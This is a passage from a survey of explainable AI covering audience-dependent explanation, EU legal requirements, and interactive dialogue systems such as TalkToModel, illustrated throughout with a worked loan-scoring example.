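Which explanations work depends on the audience. A novice in science can eventually become an expert and master the best explanations in her field, but a doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system is not expected to become a computer scientist. A simplified model of the system must therefore suit the user's background knowledge, expertise and available time. It must also match the original system and make clear where it stops matching. Páez complains that researchers have entirely neglected the time users have.

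A person's own judgment doesn't settle whether she has understood an explanation. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand it, because he can't say what would happen if human activity stopped. Similarly, an applicant who can repeat "it was my debt" but doesn't know whether paying off half of it would help has not understood much.

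Páez goes further and denies that trying out different inputs gives a person real counterfactual understanding, which he thinks requires knowledge of how the model works. That seems too strict for the applicant. She can learn that 6,700 less debt would have been enough if somebody reruns the model with that change, even if the model is a neural network. His point is more convincing for cases that nobody has run.

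Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson developed Explanatory Pragmatism, a framework for medical AI in which explainability has a single definition but depends on context, audience and purpose. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) refines the framework using research on AI literacy and describes explanation as a goal-directed activity that takes place in a particular situation.

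Depending on her purpose, a user may need information that she would not get by asking about a particular decision. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI In Context*, note that many post hoc explanations help engineers more than the people who use the system. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic program needs to know why it is reliable, whether it is appropriate for the task and whether it has been calibrated to her setting. They call this an "institutional explanation", which would not explain any single diagnosis.

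### Finding out what users need

Most of the software engineers' definitions mention a target group and its representatives, but somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and what its members want. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) gives this job to a requirements engineer, who mediates between users and developers. She identifies the people concerned, records what each needs explained and why, and gets them to agree on a vocabulary. She then negotiates what is feasible and works out how much explainability is enough for whom. Habiba and colleagues propose this role but don't report any trials of it.

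Judging explainability by representative members of a group can overlook members who don't understand the explanation. If one applicant in ten reads the language too poorly to follow a letter, the lender's system still counts as explainable to applicants. The lender could treat such applicants as a separate group, but the definitions do not require it to.

Designers can also start from a list of likely questions. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller (not the Miller who wrote the review) interviewed 20 design practitioners and published a question bank in 2020. The table applies the main kinds of question from their question bank to the lending formula. The last question comes from the colleague, who scored 6.

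| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did you look at? | Income, debt and years in job |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong about people? | The formula doesn't show this; the lender needs repayment records |
| How | How do you calculate the score? | 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in job |
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | You scored 3 and needed 5 |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me, as you did him? | He owes 10,000 less |
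| What if | What if I earned 5,000 more? | You would score 4, which is still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Two more years in your job, for example |
| How to still be this | How much more could I owe and still pass? | About 3,300 |

A user can read a model completely and still not know how well it performs, so making a model interpretable does not meet every need for explanation. The question bank is also limited because it is based on interviews with people who design for users, and they may not know about questions that users never raise with them. Dialogue is another way to discover what a particular person needs.

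### Understanding as a set of abilities

If a definition of explainability requires understanding, applying it means measuring understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six clusters. The tests in the table are examples for the lending formula.

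| Ability | What someone with this ability could do |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Say what "score: 3" refers to |
| Assessing | Notice that the lender has recorded the wrong income, or that a rule is unfair |
| Predicting | Say which of ten invented applicants would pass |
| Intervening | Name a change that would get her the loan or, for a developer, change the formula to achieve some goal |
| Explaining | Tell a friend in her own words what led to the refusal |
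| Designing | Construct a scoring system that meets given requirements |

Abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, but the order is not strict. Someone may be able to explain how a score came about without the expertise to judge whether it is appropriate. Not every explanation should aim for the most demanding ability; an applicant, for example, does not need to be able to design a credit model.

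Researchers already test most of these abilities. In a 2014 study that Speith and colleagues cite, Piltaver and colleagues asked people to work out what a decision tree would output for a given input and which values to change to get a different result. Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested designing.

Sokol and Flach rule out asking people whether they understand. In a 2002 study, Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects and found that they consistently overrated their own understanding. Sokol and Flach suggest that a system could question the person receiving the explanation, much as a teacher examines a pupil.

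A badly designed test can also mislead, because someone may repeat an explanation without understanding it or guess the right answer. If there are only two possible outcomes, a person tossing a coin will predict the outcome of one application correctly half the time, but will get at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time. Speith and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to rephrase the explanation and to make predictions about a range of cases. They accept that abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding, since a person may understand something but be unable to put it into words.

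Maya Krishnan would drop the notion of understanding and work directly on goals such as fairness. This is reasonable for some goals, since an auditor can compare loan approval rates for men and women without understanding how the model works. It is less helpful for an applicant who wants to contest a loan refusal, because she has to know which facts mattered before she can say that the lender got one wrong.

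### One text, two readers

A lender might give everyone the same text: "We approve applicants if 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in job is at least 5, counting income and debt in tens of thousands."

An auditor checking for age discrimination can work out from this formula that each year in the job counts as much as 5,000 of income. A 25-year-old who started work at 18 can have at most seven points for years in the job. A 55-year-old might have thirty, and the difference of 23 points is worth 115,000 of income. The auditor can predict that the formula will tend to favour older applicants over younger ones with the same income and debt, and she knows to ask for approval rates by age.

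An applicant who is not used to formulas can't tell from the same text whether she narrowly missed the cut-off or what she should change. A different letter, "You would have got the loan if you had owed 6,700 less", would help her change the outcome, but the auditor would learn almost nothing about age from it.

Background knowledge can also make a reader misunderstand a correct display. Sokol and Flach report a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training looked at a drawing of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that its first question was the most important. Sokol and Flach therefore distinguish transparency from explainability. A very large decision tree remains transparent, since nothing about it is hidden, but most people can't reason through it. An algorithm can restore explainability by doing some of the reasoning for them, for example by finding a similar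 case with the opposite result.

The two texts show that whether a text explains something depends on the reader. They don't show that the system's explainability also depends on the reader, because a lender that can write both texts can explain its formula to both readers. A neural network is a clearer case of that dependence. The lender can run the network again with a lower debt and give the applicant a correct answer about her own case, but it may be unable to tell the auditor how the network treats long service across all applicants. The network is then explainable to the applicant for her purpose but not to the auditor for hers.

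### What definitions leave out

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 articles found by early 2024, which contain 121 user studies. It sorts the wording of the definitions in these articles by where explanation is needed, why, for whom, what it contains and how the system conveys it.

The clearest gap is that most definitions refer to a "user" or "human" without specifying which kind, although researchers know that data scientists and managers need different explanations. Many of the studies are equally vague about their participants. Only 34 of the 121 reported how much the participants knew about AI.

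Definitions also focus on models and systems, and rarely cover how developers prepared the data. In the lender's case, this would leave out which past applicants it used to choose the weights. Definitions also name aims such as trust or comprehensibility without specifying the intended relationship between person and system. That relationship matters because an explanation meant to make users rely on a system may be quite different from one meant to let them keep control of it.

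Zhang and colleagues also find that definitions, designs and evaluations don't match. Of the 126 measurements of explainability they counted, ten concerned whether an explanation was understandable and 14 concerned its accuracy or fidelity. Both kinds belong to categories that researchers measured mainly through participants' own reports. Participants can say whether an explanation seems accurate, but they usually can't see the model it describes. Zhang and colleagues recommend first defining explainability, including who the explanation is for, and then choosing a design and measurements that fit the definition.

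### Is explainability still a property of the system?

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that critics do not regard explainability as a stable concept. Making it depend on users seems to prove them right. If a lender expands into a country where few people can read its letters, its system is not explainable to typical applicants there, even though its code has not changed. An engineer might reasonably ask how she can build an explainable system if its explainability depends on how well its users read.

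Many properties that engineers and regulators deal with depend on the user. A dose of a drug can be safe for adults and dangerous for infants, and the label has to say so. A certificate of explainability could likewise name the audience and the purpose, and lapse when either changes. This makes certification more laborious but not arbitrary, because whether typical applicants can predict a lender's decisions after reading its letter explaining one is a matter of fact.

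Explainability also depends partly on the system. If neither the scoring program nor anyone else keeps a record of the figures the program used, nobody can explain last year's refusals to anyone, however clever. Engineers can require such records without knowing who will ask for an explanation.

### Satisfaction with a false account

The more serious worry is that an audience-dependent standard rewards whatever pleases the audience. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) cites a study in which social-media users felt more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Explanations could easily satisfy people in the same way, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose the lender's neural network refuses the applicant because of her postcode, but a letter tells her that she has not been in her job long enough.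 She may find this clear, plausible and even useful, and wait two years to reapply, although more time in her job would not change the decision.

Páez's requirement that understanding be objective, and the tests that Speith and colleagues propose, deal with part of this. The applicant would predict that she will pass in two years, and running the network with two more years in the job would show that she is wrong. But a test can miss a false account that gives the right predictions. Applicants with the wrong explanation of the two lenders' formulas, which used years in the job and years at the address, would get every case right if the test used only people who had moved house when they changed jobs.

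The better reply is to make correctness a separate requirement. Rosenfeld and Richardson's terminology already allows for this. They call an interpretation "explicit" to the extent that its intended user understands it, and "faithful" to the extent that its logic resembles the model's. A "justification" gives the user reasons to accept a decision and need not be faithful at all. The lender could write two requirements:

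1. Every statement in a letter about what would have changed the decision must hold when the lender reruns the model with that change.
2. After reading the letter, at least 80% of a sample of applicants must be able to pick out, from several possible changes, one that would have got them the loan.

The published formula would probably pass the first test and fail the second. The letter about years in the job would fail both, because more years would not have changed the network's decision. Applying the two tests separately shows the lender what to repair, which a single score for "explanation quality" would not.

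An explanation can be correct without being complete. Páez points out that an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though that physics is strictly speaking false. A simplified explanation can pass the first test if it is limited to the cases in which its claims hold.

### Facts that no user has asked for

If an explanation is an answer to somebody's question, facts that nobody asks about may never be disclosed. An applicant is unlikely to ask whether the lender chose its weights using only data from customers in one city, and an auditor might not think to ask either. Collecting more questions from users might not help, because people can't ask about a problem they have no reason to suspect.

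This is a difficulty for accounts that start from the questions people actually ask, but less of one for accounts that start from purposes. The auditor's purpose is to find out whether the lender treats people lawfully. The origin of the weights is relevant to that purpose, so the lender should tell her about it even if she has not thought to ask. Speith and colleagues reason similarly about an auditor of a hiring system. He needs more than an explanation of individual rejections, because he has to be able to assess the statistical properties of the system's decisions and predict that they will stay fair.

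Knowing users' purposes is not quite enough to make a system explainable, because no one can list in advance everything a future auditor will need. A sensible lender would therefore keep its data, earlier versions of the model and records of its decisions, whatever users say they want. Some later explanations would be impossible without this archive, though keeping it does not by itself explain anything to anyone.

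### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, "intelligible" means understandable to an average member of the intended audience. This standard is close to the software engineers' idea of a representative of the target group. An explanation can meet it even if some applicants do not understand the explanation.

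The Court of Justice applied these articles to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so a plausible account of how lenders usually decide would not be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would also fail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The explanation must be both correct and intelligible because the person needs it to contest the decision.

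The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act extends to decisions that a human ultimately makes. It applies only if the affected person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR will often take precedence. The article doesn't specify to whom the "clear and meaningful" explanations must be clear, but since the right belongs to the affected person, they presumably have to be clear to her or to someone like her.

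It is less certain when people can use Article 86. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not formally cover it. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under the Act, so a refused applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

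Neither law requires the explanation to be interactive. The person has to ask for it, and a single well-written letter can then satisfy both provisions. She can complain if the letter is not intelligible, but neither provision gives her an express right to ask a follow-up question. For many automated decisions, the GDPR also lets her give her point of view to a human being and contest the result. That exchange is about the decision, and the human doesn't have to answer further questions about how the score works.

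## How an interactive explanation proceeds

The content of an interactive explanation depends on what the explainee asks or does, whereas a letter has the same content for every reader. Systems differ in how much they let the explainee influence the explanation.

### Four degrees of interaction

The simplest systems let the explainee choose among prepared views. A lender's website might have one tab for the applicant's score, one for a chart of what raised and lowered it, and one for a similar applicant who was approved. Clicking through the tabs does not change their content. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All: The Promise of Interactive Explanations for Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) says of such tools that "the system is interactive but the explanation is not".

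An applicant has more influence if she can change her own figures and see the new result, though she must guess which changes are worth trying. Sokol and Flach built a system that removes some of this guesswork by explaining the outputs of a decision tree with counterfactuals. The user decides which inputs a counterfactual may mention. An applicant with no hope of a pay rise would exclude income, and the counterfactuals would then mention only her debt and her years in the job.

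Sokol and Flach warn that letting people experiment freely can reveal how the model works. An applicant who changes one figure at a time and sees each new score can work out the weights of the lending formula, even more directly than from a few counterfactuals.

Follow-up questions let each answer build on the last. A system can interpret "What if I also waited a year?" only if it has kept a record of what she asked before.

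At the highest degree, the explainer and the explainee decide together what needs explaining. An applicant may start by asking about being refused and realize during the exchange that she needs to know whether to change jobs. Few systems support anything like this. *Social Explainable AI* (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing, 2023), the report of a research meeting, draws on a survey of explanation interfaces by Chromik and Butz, which found few approaches in which a person and a system share the task and jointly track their progress.

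### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1991 that giving a causal explanation is a kind of conversation. Someone explains something to someone else, so the ordinary rules of conversation apply. He took these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice. Under Grice's four maxims, a speaker should say only what she has good grounds to believe (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

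A letter listing every change that would have got the applicant her loan could satisfy the maxim of quality and still violate the maxim of quantity. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* criticizes software for this when it outputs a set of counterfactuals all at once, though a few might be enough for the user. Someone explaining by letter has to guess how much is enough, but in a conversation they can say a little and wait for the next question.

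Some builders of expert systems worked along these lines. MYCIN answered follow-up questions, but it gave every doctor the same answers. In 1991, Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris set out requirements for better explanation facilities. These included being natural to use, and Moore and Paris stressed that a system needs a model of its user. Moore's system kept the plan behind each explanation so it could try a different approach if the user did not understand. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which explained electronic circuits, started with assumptions about what the user knew. It used these assumptions to choose a strategy and decide whether to include background information, and it revised them during the conversation.

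The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a model for such conversations, in which the participants open the dialogue, exchange questions and explanations, and close it. They also shift from explaining to an "examination dialogue" to determine whether the explanation succeeded. For example, after explaining a refusal, a clerk might ask the applicant whether paying off half her debt would have been enough.

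### A protocol drawn from real conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, thought that models like Walton's were too idealised, because nobody had derived them from data. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, supreme court hearings, chatbot conversations and question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They labelled the parts of each dialogue by hand, for instance as a "why" question, an explanation or an argument, and looked for regular sequences. The resulting protocol works roughly as follows:

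1. Someone asks a question, or the explainer volunteers an explanation.
2. If there was a question, the explainer answers it or asks what it means.
3. The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks for more, or disputes it.
4. A dispute opens a smaller dialogue inside the first, in which either side can concede, object or explain further.
5. The dialogue ends with an explanation or an acknowledgement. A question about a new topic starts another one.

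People often argued with other people in the interviews and hearings but hardly ever with chatbots. They may have accepted the chatbots' explanations, or they may have seen no point in arguing.

Madumal and colleagues then tested the protocol in a board game where an assistant predicted the opponent's moves. A hidden human operator wrote the assistant's messages, and 96 of the 101 dialogues fitted the protocol. Because the operator was following the protocol, only the players' half of each conversation tested it. The other five did not fit because players made several dialogue moves at once, such as asking a question and raising an objection before the assistant had replied.

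The protocol has no examination stage. Madumal and colleagues treat the explainee's acknowledgement as the sign that she has understood. An applicant who types "OK" would meet this condition even if she had given up, and people tend to overrate their own understanding. Walton's examination stage seems worth keeping whenever the explainee will act on what she has learned.

### The permitted moves in one dialogue model

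*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* presents a stricter model, a game in which each side may make only certain moves. The model is meant for classifiers built from readable rules. In the paper's example, a classifier decides that a beer is a Blanche, and the user can make five kinds of request.

| Request | Example | Reply | When the system refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
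| Why | Why is it a Blanche? | Its colour is pale and its bitterness is low | It has no explanation to offer |
| Why not | Why isn't it a Stout? | It would be if its colour were black and its bitterness high | It has no counterfactual to offer |
| Detail | How high is "high"? | Between 47 and 250 | It has no figures for the term |
| Clarification | What is bitterness? | A dictionary-style definition | Its knowledge base has no definition |
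| Alternative | Can you give me another explanation? | The next most relevant one | It cannot generate another |

The system keeps lists that determine what the user may ask next. When it offers an explanation, it lists the features in it. The user can ask once for each feature's definition and once for its exact range, and after each request the system crosses the feature off the relevant list. She can ask for an alternative only to an explanation she has already received, and the system then removes the old explanation from a list of those she has kept. Whatever is on that list when she accepts or rejects the classifier's prediction counts as the explanation she prefers. This explanation may overlap only slightly with the set the software ranked highest.

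The user therefore shapes the explanation only by selecting from what the software can generate. None of the five requests lets her ask what would happen if she changed a particular figure. She also can't dispute the facts. The paper argues that nobody can attack the data behind a prediction, only the explanation of it, so a user who disagrees can do little more than request an alternative. This limit hardly matters in the beer example, but a loan applicant whose income the lender has recorded wrongly would need one of the moves for disputing a claim that Madumal and colleagues allow. In their board game, a player told the assistant that it was wrong about where the opponent was heading, and the assistant accepted the correction.

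### Co-construction

In the models described so far, the explainee asks about something she can already name. Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn University and her co-authors think this gives the explainee too small a role. They find three faults in earlier work on explainable AI.

The first is that researchers treat the explainee as passive. They consider an explanation complete once it accurately describes how the system works internally, as if anyone given this information would understand it and be able to act on it.

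Second, they reduce the social side of explaining to personalisation. The system classifies the explainee by her role, expertise or personality, and fits the explanation to that profile. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype began this way, by asking users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. But the explainee's understanding changes as she listens, and a profile made at the start does not reflect those changes.

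Third, they assume the gap in her knowledge exists before the conversation and stays the same throughout. Rohlfing and her co-authors think this suits scientific explanations better than everyday ones, in which a person may fill one gap and discover another. She may also need a different kind of understanding from the one the explainer had in mind. Someone learning to drive has to know what the pedals do, but not much about how the engine works.

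They therefore call the explanandum a "moving target". In their example, an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training to a woman looking for work. She might want reasons so that she can challenge the recommendation, or advice on what to do next. Once she has learned something about the health services, where the new jobs are, she may have questions she could not have asked before. This is why they describe explaining as co-construction, a joint effort by both sides.

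The account relies on two mechanisms, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of whether the other person is following, such as a question, a hesitation or a wrong conclusion. Scaffolding means adjusting the help to what that person can already do. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond their ability and withdraw the help as the children improve. In co-construction, each side can scaffold the other, since an explainee who says what confuses her helps the explainer.

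Rohlfing and her co-authors write this down in symbols, which one can simplify as follows:

- C(t) is what the explainee understands at time t.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t), based on the signs she gives.
- G(t) is what the explainer currently wants her to understand.

Monitoring updates M(t), and scaffolding is meant to close the gap between M(t) and G(t). The target, G(t), can change too. Suppose a clerk wants the applicant to be able to tell which repayments would get her the loan. If she says "so any repayment will do", he learns that she doesn't know how far she fell short, and explains that next.

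The account also covers a larger scale, called social practice. People already know roughly how explaining goes and what to expect of an adviser and a customer before either has spoken. Research in linguistics divides explaining into five jobs: establishing that the topic is relevant, settling what is to be explained (the explanandum), setting out how things are related, closing, and moving on to other talk. Settling the explanandum is thus part of the conversation, so the explainer does not have to do it beforehand.

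This is a framework for research rather than a design an engineer could implement. Rohlfing and her co-authors list as open questions how the explainer infers M(t), how it measures the gap and how it should respond. Their formal version leaves out social practice. Some of the evidence is also indirect. In a 2004 experiment by Clark and Krych, one person told another how to build a Lego model, and pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This shows that monitoring matters for giving instructions. It plausibly matters as much for explaining a decision, but that is less certain.

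Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, in *Social explainable AI*, a handbook from 2026, turn these ideas into a definition. Social explainable AI consists of systems that interact with users in a way that lets the explaining adapt to them step by step, as the context unfolds, to yield a relevant explanation. Both the human and the AI must be active partners. The book names three dimensions:

- Patternedness: different contexts give people different roles, which affect the explanation.
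- Incrementality: each partner builds on what the other has contributed.
- Multimodality: the system communicates in several ways, for instance with speech and pictures.

Främling's example of who needs such systems is close to the lending case. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems*, he says that existing tools mainly serve professionals, while people whose loan applications fail cannot use the information. The definition requires a "relevant" explanation but does not mention correctness.

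### From question to computation

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system that can answer follow-up questions about any classifier that takes tables of data as input. TalkToModel uses a language model to translate the user's question into a short program. Other software runs the program, and the system puts the results into a prepared sentence.

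The programs combine about two dozen operations. If a lender connected TalkToModel to its neural network, a loan officer's questions might turn into programs like these:

| Question | Operations | What the software computes |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse her? | Filter to her file, explain | How much each input mattered |
| What would get her approved? | Filter to her file, find counterfactuals | Changes that reverse the result |
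| What if she owed 5,000 less? | Filter to her file, change debt, predict | The network's output for the changed file |
| Which applicants does the model get wrong? | Find mistakes | Patterns among its errors |
| And among people with over ten years in the job? | New filter, repeat the previous operation | The same analysis for the new group |

The last question makes no sense by itself. TalkToModel handles such questions with operations that retrieve the most recent group or analysis from the conversation. If that group was defined by an earlier one, the system keeps going back until it has the full description.

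The language model must learn the vocabulary of each new dataset. Slack and colleagues wrote sample questions with gaps in them and paired each with the right program. The system fills the gaps with the dataset's own terms, such as "income" and "debt", which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. As the trained model writes a program, the software blocks every symbol that the grammar does not allow next, so the finished program always follows the grammar. Slack and colleagues report that the grammar can express 30 of the 31 core questions they took from Liao and colleagues' question bank.

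When a user asks why, the system also has to choose an explanation method. It tries SHAP and four versions of LIME, which differ in how large a neighbourhood they imitate, and scores each one with

Faith = Σₖ average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k inputs)|

Here f is the model, x is the case, and k runs from 1 to half the number of inputs, rounded down. If a method has correctly identified the important inputs, adding a little noise to them should change the prediction a lot, so the system picks the method with the highest total. If two totals are nearly equal, it picks the method whose ranking changes least when the input changes slightly.

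This is better than using whichever method is installed, but the test can be coarse. The lender's data has only three inputs, so k never exceeds 1 and the test checks only the input that each method ranks first. Two methods that both rank debt first would get nearly the same total, even if one were badly wrong about income. The winner is also only the best of the five candidates, and all five could be poor.

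Slack and colleagues used prepared sentences for the answers so that the system would not invent anything. They suggest that future systems could let a language model write the answers, provided it bases them on the computed results.

### A model of the user

TalkToModel keeps track of the conversation but not of what the user has understood, and it mostly waits for her questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a language model helps a person understand it through a conversation of many turns. The model builds a picture of what she knows, needs and misunderstands, while she builds a better picture of the model. It also takes the initiative by offering clarifications or suggesting topics she hasn't asked about.

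The model's picture of the user can be implicit. If she mentions that she knows nothing about string theory, the remark stays in the conversation and can influence later answers. The picture can also be explicit, such as an organised record of what she has understood and where she is confused. Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no such picture would have to rely on luck or on very long answers. They compare the model's task to that of a teacher who finds the problems a pupil can solve only with guidance, an idea much like scaffolding.

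Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. A conversation follows the user's interests, so it may never touch on some important behaviour of the model. It also relies on the model to cooperate. They think methods that inspect the network directly may be more suitable for detecting deception and for other high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internal activity, to see whether its explanations fit the changes. A conversation also leaves nothing that others can easily check, so they recommend that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

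Their examples are hypothetical, and they did not build or test a system. Their argument also has a gap for anyone who wants faithful explanations, because a good picture of the user helps a model choose what to say and how to say it but adds no information about what produced the model's output. The model's stated reasons may therefore suit the user well and still be as unfaithful as before.

A lender can avoid some of this risk by having the language model conduct the conversation and track the applicant's understanding, while separate software computes every result the model reports, as in TalkToModel.

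### The refused loan as a dialogue

Suppose the lender builds such a system for its original formula, and the applicant from the running example uses it. Each row of the table is one exchange.

| What the applicant says | What the system learns about her | Computation | What the system answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks why the lender refused her. | She wants a reason but hasn't said what she expected. | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3; the cut-off is 5 | She was two points short. Is she comparing herself with anyone? |
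| Her colleague got a loan. He has the same salary and starting date, and told her he owes 10,000. | She wants to know what sets her apart from him. | Her file with a debt of 10,000: 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 | If his figures are as she says, the difference is their debts. |
| She can pay off 5,000 and asks if she should reapply now. | She has moved on to what to do, and may think that any repayment is enough. | Now: 8 − 4.5 + 1 = 4.5. In a year: 8 − 4.5 + 2 = 5.5 | She would still be half a point short, but would pass in a year. |
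| She will wait a year, then. She is about to start a new job that pays 2,000 more. | She doesn't know that her years in the job start again from zero. | New job, in a year: 8.4 − 4.5 + 1 = 4.9 | She would just miss the cut-off. What does she think would happen if she paid off 10,000 instead? |
| She thinks the lender would refuse her because of the new job. | She believes that changing jobs rules her out. | 8.4 − 3 + 1 = 6.4 | She would pass. The new job costs her 0.6 points compared with staying, and the extra repayment gains her 1.5. |
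| She asks if the lender will definitely approve her next year. | She is about to rely on the answer. | None | The system can only apply today's formula. A member of staff would have to say whether it might change. |

The questions are first about the refusal, then the colleague, then the repayment and finally the new job. Nobody could have listed the last question in advance, because the system had no information about the job and the applicant did not know it mattered.

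The system checks her understanding by asking her to predict a new case. Her answer reveals a mistake, probably caused by the system's previous reply, and the system then helps her by comparing the sizes of the two effects. Under Madumal and colleagues' protocol, the dialogue could have ended one exchange earlier if she had typed "OK", and she might then have turned down the new job for no good reason.

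The same dialogue would work with a neural network, but the system would have to run the network for each case. A statement like "the extra repayment gains her 1.5 points" would then come from comparing two runs, and might not be true of anyone else.

### Where the process breaks

The system may misread the question. Suppose the applicant asks, "What if I paid off half?" Paying off half of her debt, or 10,000, would give her a score of 6 and get her the loan. If the system takes "half" to mean half a unit in the formula, it subtracts 5,000, gets a score of 4.5 and tells her she would fail.

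TalkToModel's best language model produced exactly the right program for 64%, 66% and 77% of the test questions on three datasets. For questions that needed a combination of operations not in its training examples, it did so 24% to 51% of the time. This measure is strict because a program that differs from the expected one may still give the right answer. Slack and colleagues report that only 6 of over 1,000 messages in their user study were beyond the system's conversational abilities. But because the system blocks ungrammatical programs, a misread question still produces a program that runs, and the user gets a confident-sounding answer to a question she didn't ask.

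TalkToModel partly guards against this by restating the question in its answers, as in "on data with age greater than 30". The lender's system could likewise begin its answer with "If you owed 15,000 instead of 20,000". The applicant could then notice the error if she read the whole sentence.

The system may also misjudge the user. The explainer closes the gap between G(t) and its estimate M(t), but it cannot observe C(t) directly. If the applicant uses a financial term correctly and the system infers that she understands credit scoring, it may leave out the point she needs. If she makes spelling mistakes and it infers that she can't handle numbers, it may give her only vague advice. Kim and colleagues warn that a language model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

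Sokol and Flach prefer to let users adjust the explanation themselves, so that the system doesn't have to model their minds beforehand, which is difficult. This works if users know what they need. The applicant in the dialogue would not have asked how a new job affects her score, so she benefited from a system that detected the problem. A reasonable compromise is for the system to show users its assumptions, for instance "I'm assuming you will stay in your current job", and let them correct these.

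An accurate picture of the user also has dangers. A lender could use it to choose answers that satisfy the user and so end complaints sooner. The chapter on manipulation and deception in the 2026 handbook by Rohlfing and colleagues discusses adaptivity and social interaction as possible means of deceiving people.

Finally, a user may ask something that no computation can answer. The formula cannot show whether taking off three points for every 10,000 of debt is fair, or whether the lender will still use the formula next year. The beer model has a refusal for each kind of request, and the operator in the board game had a fixed reply for questions he could not answer. A language model without such limits can easily produce a fluent reply instead. The lender could require the system to attach a record of the computation to every claim about the applicant's case, and to pass the question to a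 member of staff if no such record exists. The system would also have to call in staff when the applicant disputes the income on file, because somebody has to look at her payslip.

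## What experiments on interactive explanation have found

A lender would want evidence that people learn more from a dialogue before replacing its letters with one. Researchers have tested this in several experiments, but the results conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things.

### What the experiments measure

Suppose a loan officer uses the lender's neural network as an adviser. She makes a provisional decision, sees the network's advice with an explanation, and then makes a final decision. Researchers could judge the explanation by its effect on any of the following:

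- Felt understanding: how strongly she agrees, say on a seven-point scale, that she understands how the network decides.
- Tested understanding: what she can do, such as predict the network's decisions on ten new applications.
- Task accuracy: how often her final decisions are right.
- Trust: her attitude to the network, for example whether she considers it reliable.
- Appropriate reliance: whether she follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

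An explanation can improve accuracy, understanding or trust without improving all three. If the network is usually right, an officer who copies its advice will be accurate without understanding the network. An officer who understands it well enough to predict its mistakes may trust it less.

Appropriate reliance takes two numbers to measure. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, use a pair of fractions that count only cases in which a person at first disagrees with the advice:

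- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which she was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own decision.

Suppose the officer disagrees with the network about six applications. The network is right about four of them, and she switches to its answer on three, so her RAIR is 0.75. It is wrong about the other two, and she keeps her own answer on one, so her RSR is 0.5. An officer who always switched would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Random switching gives an average sum of 1 however often she switches, so a sum well above 1 suggests that she can tell good advice from bad. An explanation that makes her switch more often whether or not the network is right will raise her RAIR and lower her RSR.

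### Early claims for interaction

Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (2021), looked back on EQUAS, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They had found that fixed explanations helped a little. Lay people taught to tell similar birds apart identified 71.09% of the test pictures correctly if they saw no explanations, 74.29% if they saw heatmaps of the important regions, and 78.77% if they saw counterfactual pictures, which showed what would have to change for the system to name the other species.

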